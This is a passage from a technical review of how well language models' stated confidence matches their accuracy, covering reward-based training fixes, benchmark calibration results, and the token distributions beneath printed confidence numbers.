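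Their first correction, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. They made four replies from each pair of answers in public preference datasets by stating each answer once with high confidence and once with low confidence. The retrained model learned to give a higher score to the high-confidence version of the better answer and to the low-confidence version of the worse answer. This training doesn't require labels for which answers are true.

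PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation. It cuts the number out of the reply, gets a reward r̂ for the remaining answer and compares this with a running average Δ of recent rewards. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

An answer that scores 1 above the average gains 0.8 if its stated confidence is 0.9 and loses 0.8 if it is 0.1.

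Both corrections reduced the calibration error, but neither gives the model an incentive to state an honest probability. The PPO-C reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so a model maximises its expected reward by stating 1 if it expects its answer to beat the average and 0 otherwise. A reward of p for a right answer and 1 − p for a wrong one has the same flaw. PPO-M only trains the reward model to distinguish high confidence from low, so it gives no incentive to state 0.7 rather than 0.9. On CommonsenseQA, the improvement came from lowering stated confidence overall, since AUROC was no better than after supervised fine-tuning. On GSM8K with direct answers, ECE was still 0.80 after PPO-C.

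The idea behind PPO-M worked better when applied to DPO. On GSM8K with reasoning, it raised Mistral's AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72 and cut its ECE from 0.42 to 0.19. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data reached an AUROC of only 0.60 and an ECE of 0.35, so the comparisons between high and low confidence scores contributed to the gain.

### Rewarding correct answers and nothing else

Developers now train reasoning models largely with rewards for answers that a program can check. These rewards don't use human preferences, but they can have the same effect on stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tested this effect on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been through RLHF. The training data came from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that the model often lacked the evidence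 it needed. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and on six datasets not used in training.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

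With the correctness reward alone, calibration improved on HotpotQA and got worse on the other datasets, probably because the trained model gave a confidence of 100% every time. In both cases accuracy and ECE add up to 1 and the AUROC is 0.50, which to within rounding are the scores of such a model. Constant 100% confidence would lower ECE on HotpotQA because accuracy had risen by 23 points. On the other datasets accuracy had hardly changed, so the higher confidence would increase the error.

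The researchers asked this model for its confidence only during testing, so its stated confidence had never affected its reward. The stated confidence still went to the same extreme as in the RLHF run with confidence prompts. Overconfidence in a finished chat model therefore doesn't establish that human raters caused it.

The network also still had some information about its uncertainty. On HotpotQA, the average token probability of the same model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72, although these probabilities were far too high overall. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50.

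### Rewarding accurate probabilities

The third row of the table comes from RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, then its confidence as a number. Its accuracy was about the same as with the correctness reward alone, but its ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.03.

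The RLCR model's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the model trained on correctness alone. Most of that improvement could have come from learning the right average confidence, since a model with 62.1% accuracy that stated 0.62 every time would score 0.235. The AUROC of 0.69 shows that the RLCR model's stated confidence also tended to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

RLCR roughly halved the base model's expected calibration error (ECE) on the six unfamiliar datasets, from 0.40 to 0.21. A second set of runs, on maths problems, transferred less well, with an ECE of 0.10 on maths and 0.25 on other subjects, where the base model's ECE was 0.45.

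Most of the benefit on HotpotQA came from the reward, not from the written analysis, which gives the model a chance to notice problems with its answer. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

Reinforcement learning isn't necessary to get this kind of result. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, started with finished chat models and adjusted the number-token distribution directly. After the model answers a question, their method reads the probability it gives to each number from 0 to 100 and computes

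loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

where qᵢ is the probability of printing the number i, and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the answer was wrong and the model had a 70% chance of printing 90 and a 30% chance of printing 50. The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.64. Ordinary gradient descent then shifts probability toward lower numbers.

The loss is a weighted average of squared errors, so expected loss is lowest when all the weight is on the number with the smallest expected error. Li and colleagues prove that this is the number nearest to the true chance of being correct. If that chance is 0.667, a model that minimises expected loss prints 67 every time.

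Training used 2,000 HotpotQA questions and took about four minutes on four graphics processors. The table shows the ECE on HotpotQA and the average ECE over four other datasets, which cover trivia, maths, implicit reasoning and common misconceptions.

| Model | HotpotQA, before | After | Other datasets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
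| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

The effect carried over to other ways of expressing confidence. The researchers trained the models on numerical confidence, then asked them to answer "high", "medium" or "low". Llama's average AUROC for these words was 0.65, compared with 0.57 before training, so the model had probably not just learned to print smaller numbers. The method also reduced Llama's accuracy by three points on HotpotQA and four on the implicit-reasoning questions.

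The choice of training questions also mattered. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on GSM8K instead, its ECE on GSM8K improved from 0.13 to 0.08, but its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23 rather than 0.04. The model learns, at least in part, how often it succeeds on a particular kind of question.

### Does the trained number report an existing belief?

Both methods show that a reward for accuracy can undo much of these models' tendency, whatever its cause, to state 90% or 100% confidence in answers they often got wrong. In one case, 2,000 examples were enough. This counts against the view that language models can't express their uncertainty in numbers, and supports the theoretical argument that a model's stated confidence depends on what its training rewarded.

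It's less clear that the new number reflects a belief the model already held. Both rewards compare the number only with whether the answer was right, not with anything inside the network. Training could have improved the score by connecting the output to an existing estimate of the answer's chances, or by building a new estimate from clues such as an obscure name in the question or, in the altered HotpotQA, a missing paragraph.

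Li and colleagues left Llama's network unchanged and trained only a single new layer to predict confidence from the network's final internal state. When they initialised this layer with the model's own word representations, it reached an average AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.67 for full training. Nearly all the information that separated right answers from wrong ones must therefore have been available before the fine-tuning. The ECE was 0.13 for the new layer and 0.11 for full training.

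But a model can have information available without holding a belief about its own answer. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained Llama to state a confidence in answers written by GPT-4o. Llama's stated confidence had a lower average ECE than GPT-4o's confidence in its own answers (0.10 compared with 0.16) and a slightly higher AUROC. Llama had no access to GPT-4o's internal state, so it can only have judged from the text of the question and answer. A model could learn to judge its own answers in the same way.

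The RLCR model's stated confidences were also often inconsistent with one another on new tasks. The researchers sampled several replies to each question and added up the average confidence the model gave to each distinct answer. Since only one answer could be right, the total shouldn't exceed 1. The totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA, but on unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded 1, though by less than after training on correctness alone.

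## Calibration tests of finished models

Users of a finished chat model can check whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, even if they can't see its token probabilities. The best-known evidence for trusting stated confidence comes from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which tested five RLHF-tuned models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat.

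### Stated confidence compared with repeated answers

The models answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA (general trivia), 1,000 from SciQ (science exams) and 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The basic prompt asked for a best guess and a probability from 0.0 to 1.0, with no explanation.

Tian and colleagues wanted to compare this number with the probability the model gave to its answer, but most of the companies didn't reveal token probabilities. They estimated it by asking each question ten times and taking the share of replies that gave the most common answer. The rival to stated confidence was therefore the resampling rate. The table gives the ECE, averaged over the five models:

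| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples | 0.106 | 0.228 | 0.428 |
| Stated, with one guess | 0.057 | 0.220 | 0.382 |
| Stated, with four guesses | 0.062 | 0.085 | 0.256 |

Tian and colleagues report that stated confidence often halved the calibration error, but the basic prompt did this only on trivia. On SciQ it made almost no difference on average, and both Claude models did worse with it than with resampling. The large gain on SciQ came from asking the model for four guesses, each with its own probability, and using the one it rated most probable.

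The idea of asking for alternative answers came from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering how they might be wrong. There may also be a simpler reason it works. If a model keeps its four probabilities from adding up to more than 1, each alternative leaves less probability for the first answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help.

Tian and colleagues also rescaled the confidences with one number fitted on a fifth of the questions, which for a yes-or-no outcome multiplies every log-odds by the same factor. This reduced GPT-4's one-guess ECE on SciQ from 0.201 to 0.084, while the ECE of the resampling rate fell only from 0.219 to 0.165. GPT-4's stated confidences were too extreme, but consistently enough that a user with some graded questions could correct much of the error.

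This is good evidence that RLHF leaves a model able to state a useful probability. Nobody had trained these models further for the test, and the number took one reply to obtain instead of ten. But the resampling rate was a weak rival. As Christiano argued, a well-trained model should give its likeliest answer every time, however unsure it is. Suppose a model is right 78% of the time and always repeats itself. Its resampling rate is always 1, so the ECE is 0.22. If it states 0.89 for every answer, the ECE is 0.11. That halves the error without any information about which answers are right. (The test was also a little unfair to the Claude models' resampling rates. Their default settings discarded unlikely tokens before sampling, which makes a model repeat itself more.)

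A better check is whether stated confidence helps a user choose which answers to keep. Tian and colleagues measured the accuracy a model would have if it answered only the questions with the highest confidence, averaged over every possible cut-off. On TriviaQA, switching from resampling to stated confidence with one guess barely changed this score for GPT-3.5 (0.87 to 0.88) or GPT-4 (0.95 to 0.94), but lowered it for Claude 1 (0.92 to 0.84) and Llama 2 (0.87 to 0.79). For Claude 1 and Llama 2, stated confidence was therefore closer to overall accuracy than resampling was, but worse at picking out the right answers.

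### The same answers, scored in different contexts

Later studies have disagreed about whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated. One reason is that an answer's token probability depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the size of this effect. They ran five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, using Tian and colleagues' one-guess prompt. They then held each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and measured the answer's token probability with different text before it.

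The token score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so answers aren't penalised for length. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 give (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6)^(1/3), or about 0.76. The table shows averages over the 20 combinations.

| Score | Mean token score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token score after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
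| Token score after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The two token scores have nearly the same average ECE, but the score after the bare question was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, while the score after the original prompt was above accuracy in all 20. The low scores probably reflect style more than doubt, since a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a sentence, which is unlikely to begin with an answer such as "Paris".

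Switching the context between the bare question and the original prompt changed the ECE gap between stated confidence and token score by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the average size of the gap after the bare question (0.304). The better-calibrated score clearly reversed in 8 of the 20 combinations, and there were also 8 clear reversals in AUROC. Stated confidence ranked answers better than the token score did after the bare question, but slightly worse on average after the original prompt.

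Most of this came from the instructions in the prompt. When Kim and Kang asked for a short guess without mentioning confidence, the results were much closer to those from the original prompt, and no combination clearly reversed between the two. Tian and colleagues sampled their ten answers with a similar prompt, so this isn't a strong objection to their comparison. But a study that reads token probabilities after a bare question could easily make the stated number look better than it is. The effect was also small for most of the models when they chose from listed options, where the answer is just a letter.

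### Rating an answer it was given

Kim and Kang also replaced the model's guess with other answers and let it write only the probability. If stated confidence measures how likely an answer is to be true, it shouldn't depend much on the wording. On TriviaQA, which lists several acceptable forms of each answer, stated confidence was 0.15 higher for the standard form than for the first listed alternative when the two differed. The standard form was usually also the one the model would have written. Somewhat lower confidence in an unusual name is reasonable, since it might refer to something else, but 0.15 is a large difference between two correct answers.

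The models stated only 0.056 more confidence in the correct answer than in another model's wrong answer to the same question. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of pairs and gave the wrong answer higher confidence in 22%. Correct answers to unrelated questions got an average confidence of 0.18, so the models weren't simply approving everything.

When a model had answered a question wrongly, it stated 0.044 more confidence in its own answer than in another model's wrong answer. The prompt didn't reveal who had written either answer, so this differs from the effect that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found by moving an answer between the user's turn and the assistant's. The difference in confidence may not be a fault, since a model has some reason to favour the answer it picked.

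On the same questions, the models' stated confidence in the correct answer differed by only 0.008 from their confidence in the wrong answer they had chosen. Such a small difference is harder to reconcile with faithfulness. Either the models were nearly indifferent between the two answers, or their stated confidence reflects little of the information that decided the choice. Kim and Kang's main results come from small models that answered without reasoning first, so larger models may do better.

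### Agreement with the model's internal probabilities

These comparisons show which score better predicts correctness. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether the two scores agree. They used 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight tasks with fixed options, the internal measure was the probability of the chosen option, rescaled so that the options' probabilities added to 1. The models also rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

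Average stated confidence and average internal confidence had a correlation of 0.48 across settings (one model on one task with one prompt), mostly because tuned models were high on both and base models were lower on both. Among tuned models alone, the correlation was about zero.

The correlation across individual questions averaged 0.135, so one score explains less than 2% of the variation in the other. This is the correlation that matters when deciding which answer to check. It was slightly higher on average for instruction-tuned models than for base models (0.17 compared with 0.12), but the difference could be chance. The stated confidence of instruction-tuned models was clearly worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.29 compared with 0.19 for base models.

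Two tasks required free-form answers, which don't have a single probability. For these, Zhang and colleagues sampled five replies, grouped those that meant the same thing and calculated the semantic entropy, which is how spread out the probability was over the groups. Stated confidence followed semantic entropy better on trivia than on questions about a conversation, and usually better in tuned models than in base models.

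Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel". If a model's internal probabilities for three answers are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 and it writes 9 out of 10 each time, the differences are lost. In their regressions, models that used a wider range of numbers had a higher correlation between stated confidence and internal probability, but also a larger average distance between the two. Telling a model to make its rating reflect its final-layer probabilities didn't significantly improve the match.

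The weak correlation between stated confidence and internal probability could come from a problem with either measure. In tuned models the internal probabilities were often close to 1, as training for the best answer should produce, and a score that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything. The internal measure may therefore have failed, and the stated number might still be sound. But the correlation was just as weak in base models, whose answer probabilities haven't been through that training, so in those models the stated number is more likely to be the problem.

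Stated confidence still contained useful information in a small test by Zhang and colleagues. They sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and took a vote. Accuracy was 73.1% when each answer counted equally and 78.3% when they weighted each vote by its stated confidence. The plain vote used a prompt that didn't ask about confidence, so the prompts may account for part of the difference, but stated confidence seems to have added information beyond how often each answer came up.

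### Recent models on hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, has become a standard test of stated confidence as well as accuracy. Its calibration error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives extra weight to large gaps. When the exam was first published, every model tested had an error above 80 points and an accuracy below 10%. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in August 2025, the ten most accurate models averaged an error of 60 points and an accuracy of 18%. By autumn 2026, on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, the ten most accurate models with a reported error averaged an error of 44 points and an accuracy of 42%.

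The error has shrunk, but by less than accuracy has risen. A model's average confidence can't be much higher than its accuracy plus its calibration error. That limit was about 78% for the 2025 group and 86% for the 2026 group, so there is no sign here that leading models in general now state lower confidence. They may just be right more often. One exception is the model in second place in 2026, which had an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20 points, so its average stated confidence was at most about 67%.

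The exam also exaggerates overconfidence, because its organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed. Imagine a perfectly calibrated model that states 90% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong. On an exam made from those 100, its average confidence would be 90% and its accuracy would be zero. Newer models weren't used to select the questions, but they probably make many of the same mistakes as the older ones.

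Some answers in the key were also wrong. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check the exam, with models helping to flag suspicious questions. They confirmed 668 questions, corrected 1,143 and couldn't settle the other 689. On the text-only questions, these corrections lowered the calibration error of GPT-5.2 from 45 to 36 and of Claude Opus 4.6 from 40 to 32, which removed about a fifth of each model's apparent overconfidence.

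The same Claude model had quite different calibration results on questions not chosen to be hard for models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known texts, and facts a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76% correctly, with an ECE of 0.07, and was underconfident in all four categories.

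Gemini 3.1 Pro tied with another model for the best Brier score of the 15 models, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model of the same generation, scored 0.367. It would have scored 0.247 if it had stated 55% confidence, its overall accuracy, every time. Within each generation, the larger model was better calibrated.

ConfidenceBench makes it easier than most tests do for models to express low confidence. Its prompt defines 25 as a random guess among four options, and a quarter of its questions are deliberately unanswerable. Models often gave a confidence of 25 on those questions, even though more than a quarter of their guesses were right.

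In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, on reading charts and on answering 41 questions about a folder of financial documents. In one version of the document test, the folder held only the relevant files, and in the other the model had to find them among many more. Confidence and accuracy are given as percentages.

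| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol: confidence | Accuracy | Fable 5: confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 97.9 | 97.1 | 89.3 | 97.1 |
| Documents, relevant files only | 98.5 | 82.9 | 91.8 | 89.4 |
| Documents, full folder | 97.7 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 80.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was about 98% on all three tasks. It was well calibrated on charts because it happened to be right 97% of the time, but it was overconfident by 16 to 19 points on documents. When given only the relevant files, it gave at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Fable 5 was underconfident on charts, its confidence was closer to its accuracy on documents, and its ratings covered more of the confidence scale. When it was given the full folder, one of the six answers it rated below 60% was right.

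The document results come from only a few questions, each asked three times. Sánchez also found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of how a date or an amount was written. After a provisional regrading, the share of wrong answers given with a stated confidence of 80% or more, across all six tested models, fell from 72% to about 50%.

Two other studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol on very different tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) had it tell AI-generated portraits from real ones and found that its average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Most models the study had tested a month earlier were overconfident, by up to 29 points.

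In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked the Ultra version to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability of success for each. They dropped 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. The model had tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it settled (AUROC 0.71), so its stated confidence carried some information even on unsolved problems.

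The model gave these numbers before trying the problems, so it was forecasting its own success, which differs from judging a finished answer. Letting the model choose the problems also made overconfidence more likely, because its list would include the conjectures whose difficulty it had most underestimated.

Overconfidence has therefore shrunk on questions of ordinary difficulty, where some of the best recent models are close to calibrated or even too cautious. It persists on hard problems, and it varies widely between models released within a few months of each other.

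### Grading against the world

Correcting an answer key can change a model's measured calibration even though the model stays the same. On the questions where Zhai and colleagues had corrected the problem or its answer, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Some of these corrections made the question clearer, so the model may have answered differently. But where only the key had been wrong, the question and any reasons to doubt the answer stayed the same. Stated confidence that faithfully reflected those reasons would have looked badly overconfident under the old key and much better calibrated under the new one.

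A good score can mislead in the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol could have got its nearly perfect average on charts just by habitually writing numbers around 98, and its results on the documents suggest that it does this. We can't tell from correctness labels whether the model is following that habit or judging each chart.

There is also some evidence that a model's stated confidence tracks its commitment more than its correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) used a prompt that explicitly asked how likely the answer was to be correct, on hard question sets that included MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. If that conclusion holds, a number that fails a calibration test may still be faithful to the model's commitment.

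## The token distribution beneath the printed number

Calibration tests use only the number a model prints. One hypothesis is that these printed probabilities are polarised, especially in JSON fields, while the distribution over number tokens beneath them is smoother and closer to what the model's information supports. If this were true, users could undo much of the distortion by averaging over that distribution, without retraining the model.

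### How to read the distribution

Suppose a model has answered a question and written `"confidence": `. Instead of letting it continue, a program can stop there and collect the probability of every token that could come next. The program keeps the tokens that are numbers, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and computes

mean = Σ v · P(v)

where v is a number the model could print and P(v) is its probability. For example:

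| Number | Probability | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.45 | 42.75 |
| 90 | 0.25 | 22.50 |
| 80 | 0.15 | 12.00 |
| 60 | 0.10 | 6.00 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Total | 1.00 | 84.25 |

A program that always takes the most likely token prints 95, but the mean of the distribution is about 84. Even unlikely low numbers can lower the mean considerably, and without the 5% probability on "20" it would be almost 88.

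The gap between the printed number and the mean can be much larger. If a model gives "100" a probability of 0.62 and "0" a probability of 0.38, it prints 100 while the mean is 62. If the claim has a 62% chance of being true, always printing 100 has an expected squared error of 0.38, compared with 0.24 for printing 62. Drawing 100 or 0 at random with the model's probabilities is worse than either, at 0.47.

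Li and colleagues, who trained models on this distribution, also left out every token that wasn't a number and rescaled the rest. This is convenient, but it can hide the chance that the model wouldn't have written a number at all, for example if it gave 0.4 of its probability to words such as "high".

When a model writes 95 as two tokens, the probability of 95 is the product of the two tokens' probabilities, and computing the exact mean requires running the model again after every possible first digit. Anyone who has the model's weights can do this. The companies' programming interfaces (APIs) return less information, and some give no token probabilities. In 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each position (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025, *Certain but not Probable?*). If those 20 tokens cover 0.98 of the probability, the missing 0.02 can move the mean by up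 to 2 points. Both companies also returned these tokens only along the text the model wrote, so if it wrote "95", they didn't give the probabilities of the digits that could have followed an "8".

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) gets around this by treating the two digits as independent and adding ten times the average tens digit to the average units digit. Suppose the tens digit is "9" with probability 0.7 and "8" with probability 0.3. After "9", the units digit is "5" with probability 0.9 and "0" otherwise; after "8", it is always "0". The exact mean is 90.15. The shortcut, using the average units digit after "9", gives 87 + 4.5 = 91.5, which is close enough for most purposes.

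The two-digit formula can be far off near 100. If a model prints 95 but had a 0.4 chance of starting "100" instead, the true mean is 97, but the formula counts the "1" as ten and gives 63. A program therefore needs a separate rule for 100. Decimals have a similar problem, because the first token of "0.95" is "0", which shows only that the model isn't printing 1.0.

### A handful of favourite numbers

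Models mostly print the same few numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, maths and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 most often, and was right on 85% of the questions where it did. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. Small models may be worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

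Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same pattern in classification. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, Qwen3-32B used eight distinct confidence values and stated exactly 95% confidence in more than half of its answers. On three other datasets it used 11 or 12 values. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also relied on a few values, with or without reasoning, and the pattern persisted on a 0–9 scale.

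In *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs* (Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues, 2025), three models stated class probabilities for 11 yes-or-no datasets. Each model used between 16 and 23 different numbers in total. When one of them, a version of Qwen, answered just "yes" or "no", the token probability of its answer took 41,671 different values. These counts come from two different kinds of reply, so comparing them does not show the token distribution beneath a printed number. The token probability of "yes" is the model's chance of giving that answer, not the average of the numbers it might have stated.

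Beyazit and colleagues looked at Qwen's probabilities for each character of numbers such as "0.95". The last digit was nearly always 0 or 5, while the first digit after the decimal point was spread over the whole range, leaning slightly toward the extremes. They suggest that models learned to favour 0 and 5 from people, who like round numbers.

Rounding of this kind does little harm by itself and is distinct from polarisation. A model that rounds a calibrated probability to the nearest 5% is off by at most 2.5 points, which adds at most about 0.0006 to its expected Brier score. The loss is serious when a model prints 95 for answers whose chances of being correct range from 60% to 99%.

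Asking for finer numbers doesn't necessarily recover the lost distinctions. When Beyazit and colleagues gave Qwen increasingly specific instructions, the number of distinct values rose from 28 to 89 and then to 179, but the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.75 to 0.66. The extra digits apparently added more noise than information. Their own method creates more thresholds by adding noise to the printed numbers, in amounts learned from data. This gives users finer control, but it also shows that thousands of distinct values don't indicate a richer belief.

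The underlying token probabilities also cluster on multiples of five. Dai and Wang examined the number tokens of LLaMA-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B on the general-knowledge questions. Of the probability on the five most likely tokens, multiples of five held 92% for LLaMA-4-Maverick and 94% for Qwen3-235B. When GPT-5.2 sampled its numbers at temperature 1, 88% were multiples of five. So when a model prints 95 but spreads its probability more widely, the alternatives are mostly other multiples of five, such as 90 and 100.

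### Answers of 0 and 100 about cancer trials

Outright polarisation is much clearer in a forecasting study of 675 Phase 3 cancer trials. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) gave four models each trial's design from a public registry, without its title or registry number, and asked for the chance that the trial ran to completion rather than stopping early. Each reply had to end with a line giving a whole number from 0 to 100. About three quarters of the trials had been completed.

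DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash gave graded forecasts on the same prompts.

| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.923 | 0.101 | 0.091 | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.874 | 0.129 | 0.123 | 71% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.868 | 0.130 | 0.125 | 69% |
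| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.767 | 0.223 | 0.148 | 67% |

Forecasting the overall completion rate, 75.4%, for every trial would have given a Brier score of 0.185. DeepSeek scored worse, even though its forecasts were clearly informative. Its Brier score fell to 0.148 once Fezzi had rescaled the forecasts with a formula fitted to known outcomes. The rescaling gave every answer of 100 the same new value, so DeepSeek's poor score came mostly from how extreme its numbers were. The forecasts were too extreme in both directions, not just too optimistic, since their average was below the completion rate.

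The forecasts also changed between runs. Fezzi ran the same prompt six times on 150 of the trials. DeepSeek gave the same forecast every time for 43% of them. But on 21% its answer jumped between 0 and 100, so a user who asked twice might have been told first that a trial was certain to finish and then that it was certain to stop. Its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.80 across runs. For a typical trial, repeated forecasts from any of the four models differed by only about 2 points, so these jumps are easy to miss in an average.

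One possible explanation is that DeepSeek was answering from memory. In a separate test, Fezzi asked the models whether they recognised each trial from its design. DeepSeek claimed to recognise all but one of the 672 trials on which it answered, and gave the exact registry number for 46% of the full set. When it named a definite outcome, it was right 72% of the time. A model that recalls an outcome has good reason to answer 0 or 100. If the memory is false, the number will be badly calibrated but still faithful to the model's own information. However, DeepSeek ranked the trials it could name no better than the rest, which is evidence against this explanation.

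All four models had some unfair help. The registry's enrolment figure for a stopped trial counts only the patients who joined before it stopped, so a low figure is a clue to the outcome. When Fezzi removed that figure, DeepSeek's Brier score worsened to 0.258, and the other three models still scored much better.

This is strong evidence that a current model can print polarised probabilities, and that models given identical prompts can differ greatly. It is not evidence that JSON causes polarisation, because only the recognition test used JSON. The forecasts came on a plain answer line, which DeepSeek wrote after reasoning. The study also doesn't show that RLHF is the cause, because Fezzi had no untuned version of DeepSeek to compare, and the three models with graded forecasts are finished products too. The study didn't read any token probabilities, so we don't know what the distribution looked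 like when DeepSeek was about to print "100".

### JSON, decimals and the choice of scale

There seems to be no published experiment that compares the probabilities a model states in JSON and in prose for the same questions. Researchers mostly use JSON because programs can read it easily. A typical prompt, in *PIE* (2025), asks for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100% in strict JSON, with no explanation. If that prompt produced more extreme numbers than an ordinary conversation, the reason might be the lack of reasoning before the number rather than the JSON format. A fair test would keep the reasoning the same in both formats, along with the order of the answer and the confidence, since a model that states its confidence first is rating an answer it hasn't written yet.

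Some evidence suggests that JSON output can even be less polarised than the token probabilities. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) had models write, in JSON, the percentage of people who would choose each answer to a survey question. It used this method because Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto had found that it worked better than reading the token probabilities of the options, which tend to be much more concentrated on a few answers than real opinion is. The task differs from stating confidence in a fact, but the finding counts against the idea that JSON fields are inherently polarised.

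Format can also affect which answers a researcher gets to analyse. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, the share of Mistral's replies that contained a readable confidence ranged from 29% to 100%, even across prompts that requested the same format. If the unreadable replies are the ones with caveats, dropping them makes the model look more confident than it is. But asking for a percentage made little difference to the models' overconfidence, which kept the same direction in all five models and changed by less than 0.10 in four of them.

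Direct comparisons of decimals with whole numbers are nearly as rare. Beyazit and colleagues found that moving from a 0–1 scale to a 0–100 scale hardly changed how many distinct values their models used. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compared a bare decimal such as 0.95 with a choice among labelled ranges. Calibration was generally worse with the bare decimal, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models, but the cause may be the missing labels rather than the decimal point. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) used prompts on 0.0–1.0 and 0–10 scales, among others, and larger models gave more consistent confidence across prompts.

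In the most thorough test of confidence scales, Dai and Wang measured how much of the information behind a model's answers its stated confidence preserved, using a ratio where 1 means all of it. A 0–20 scale did better than the usual 0–100 scale for all seven models they compared, raising the ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. Finer resolution can't explain the gain, because a 0–20 scale has only as many steps as there are multiples of five between 0 and 100. The smaller scale may help because it keeps models from giving their habitual 95.

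Calibration also seemed to improve, but probably mostly because of how the answers were grouped. Dai and Wang found that GPT-5.2's ECE on the general-knowledge questions fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with the answers grouped into confidence ranges of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with equal numbers of answers in each group. ECE is unreliable when most of the answers have the same two or three confidence values.

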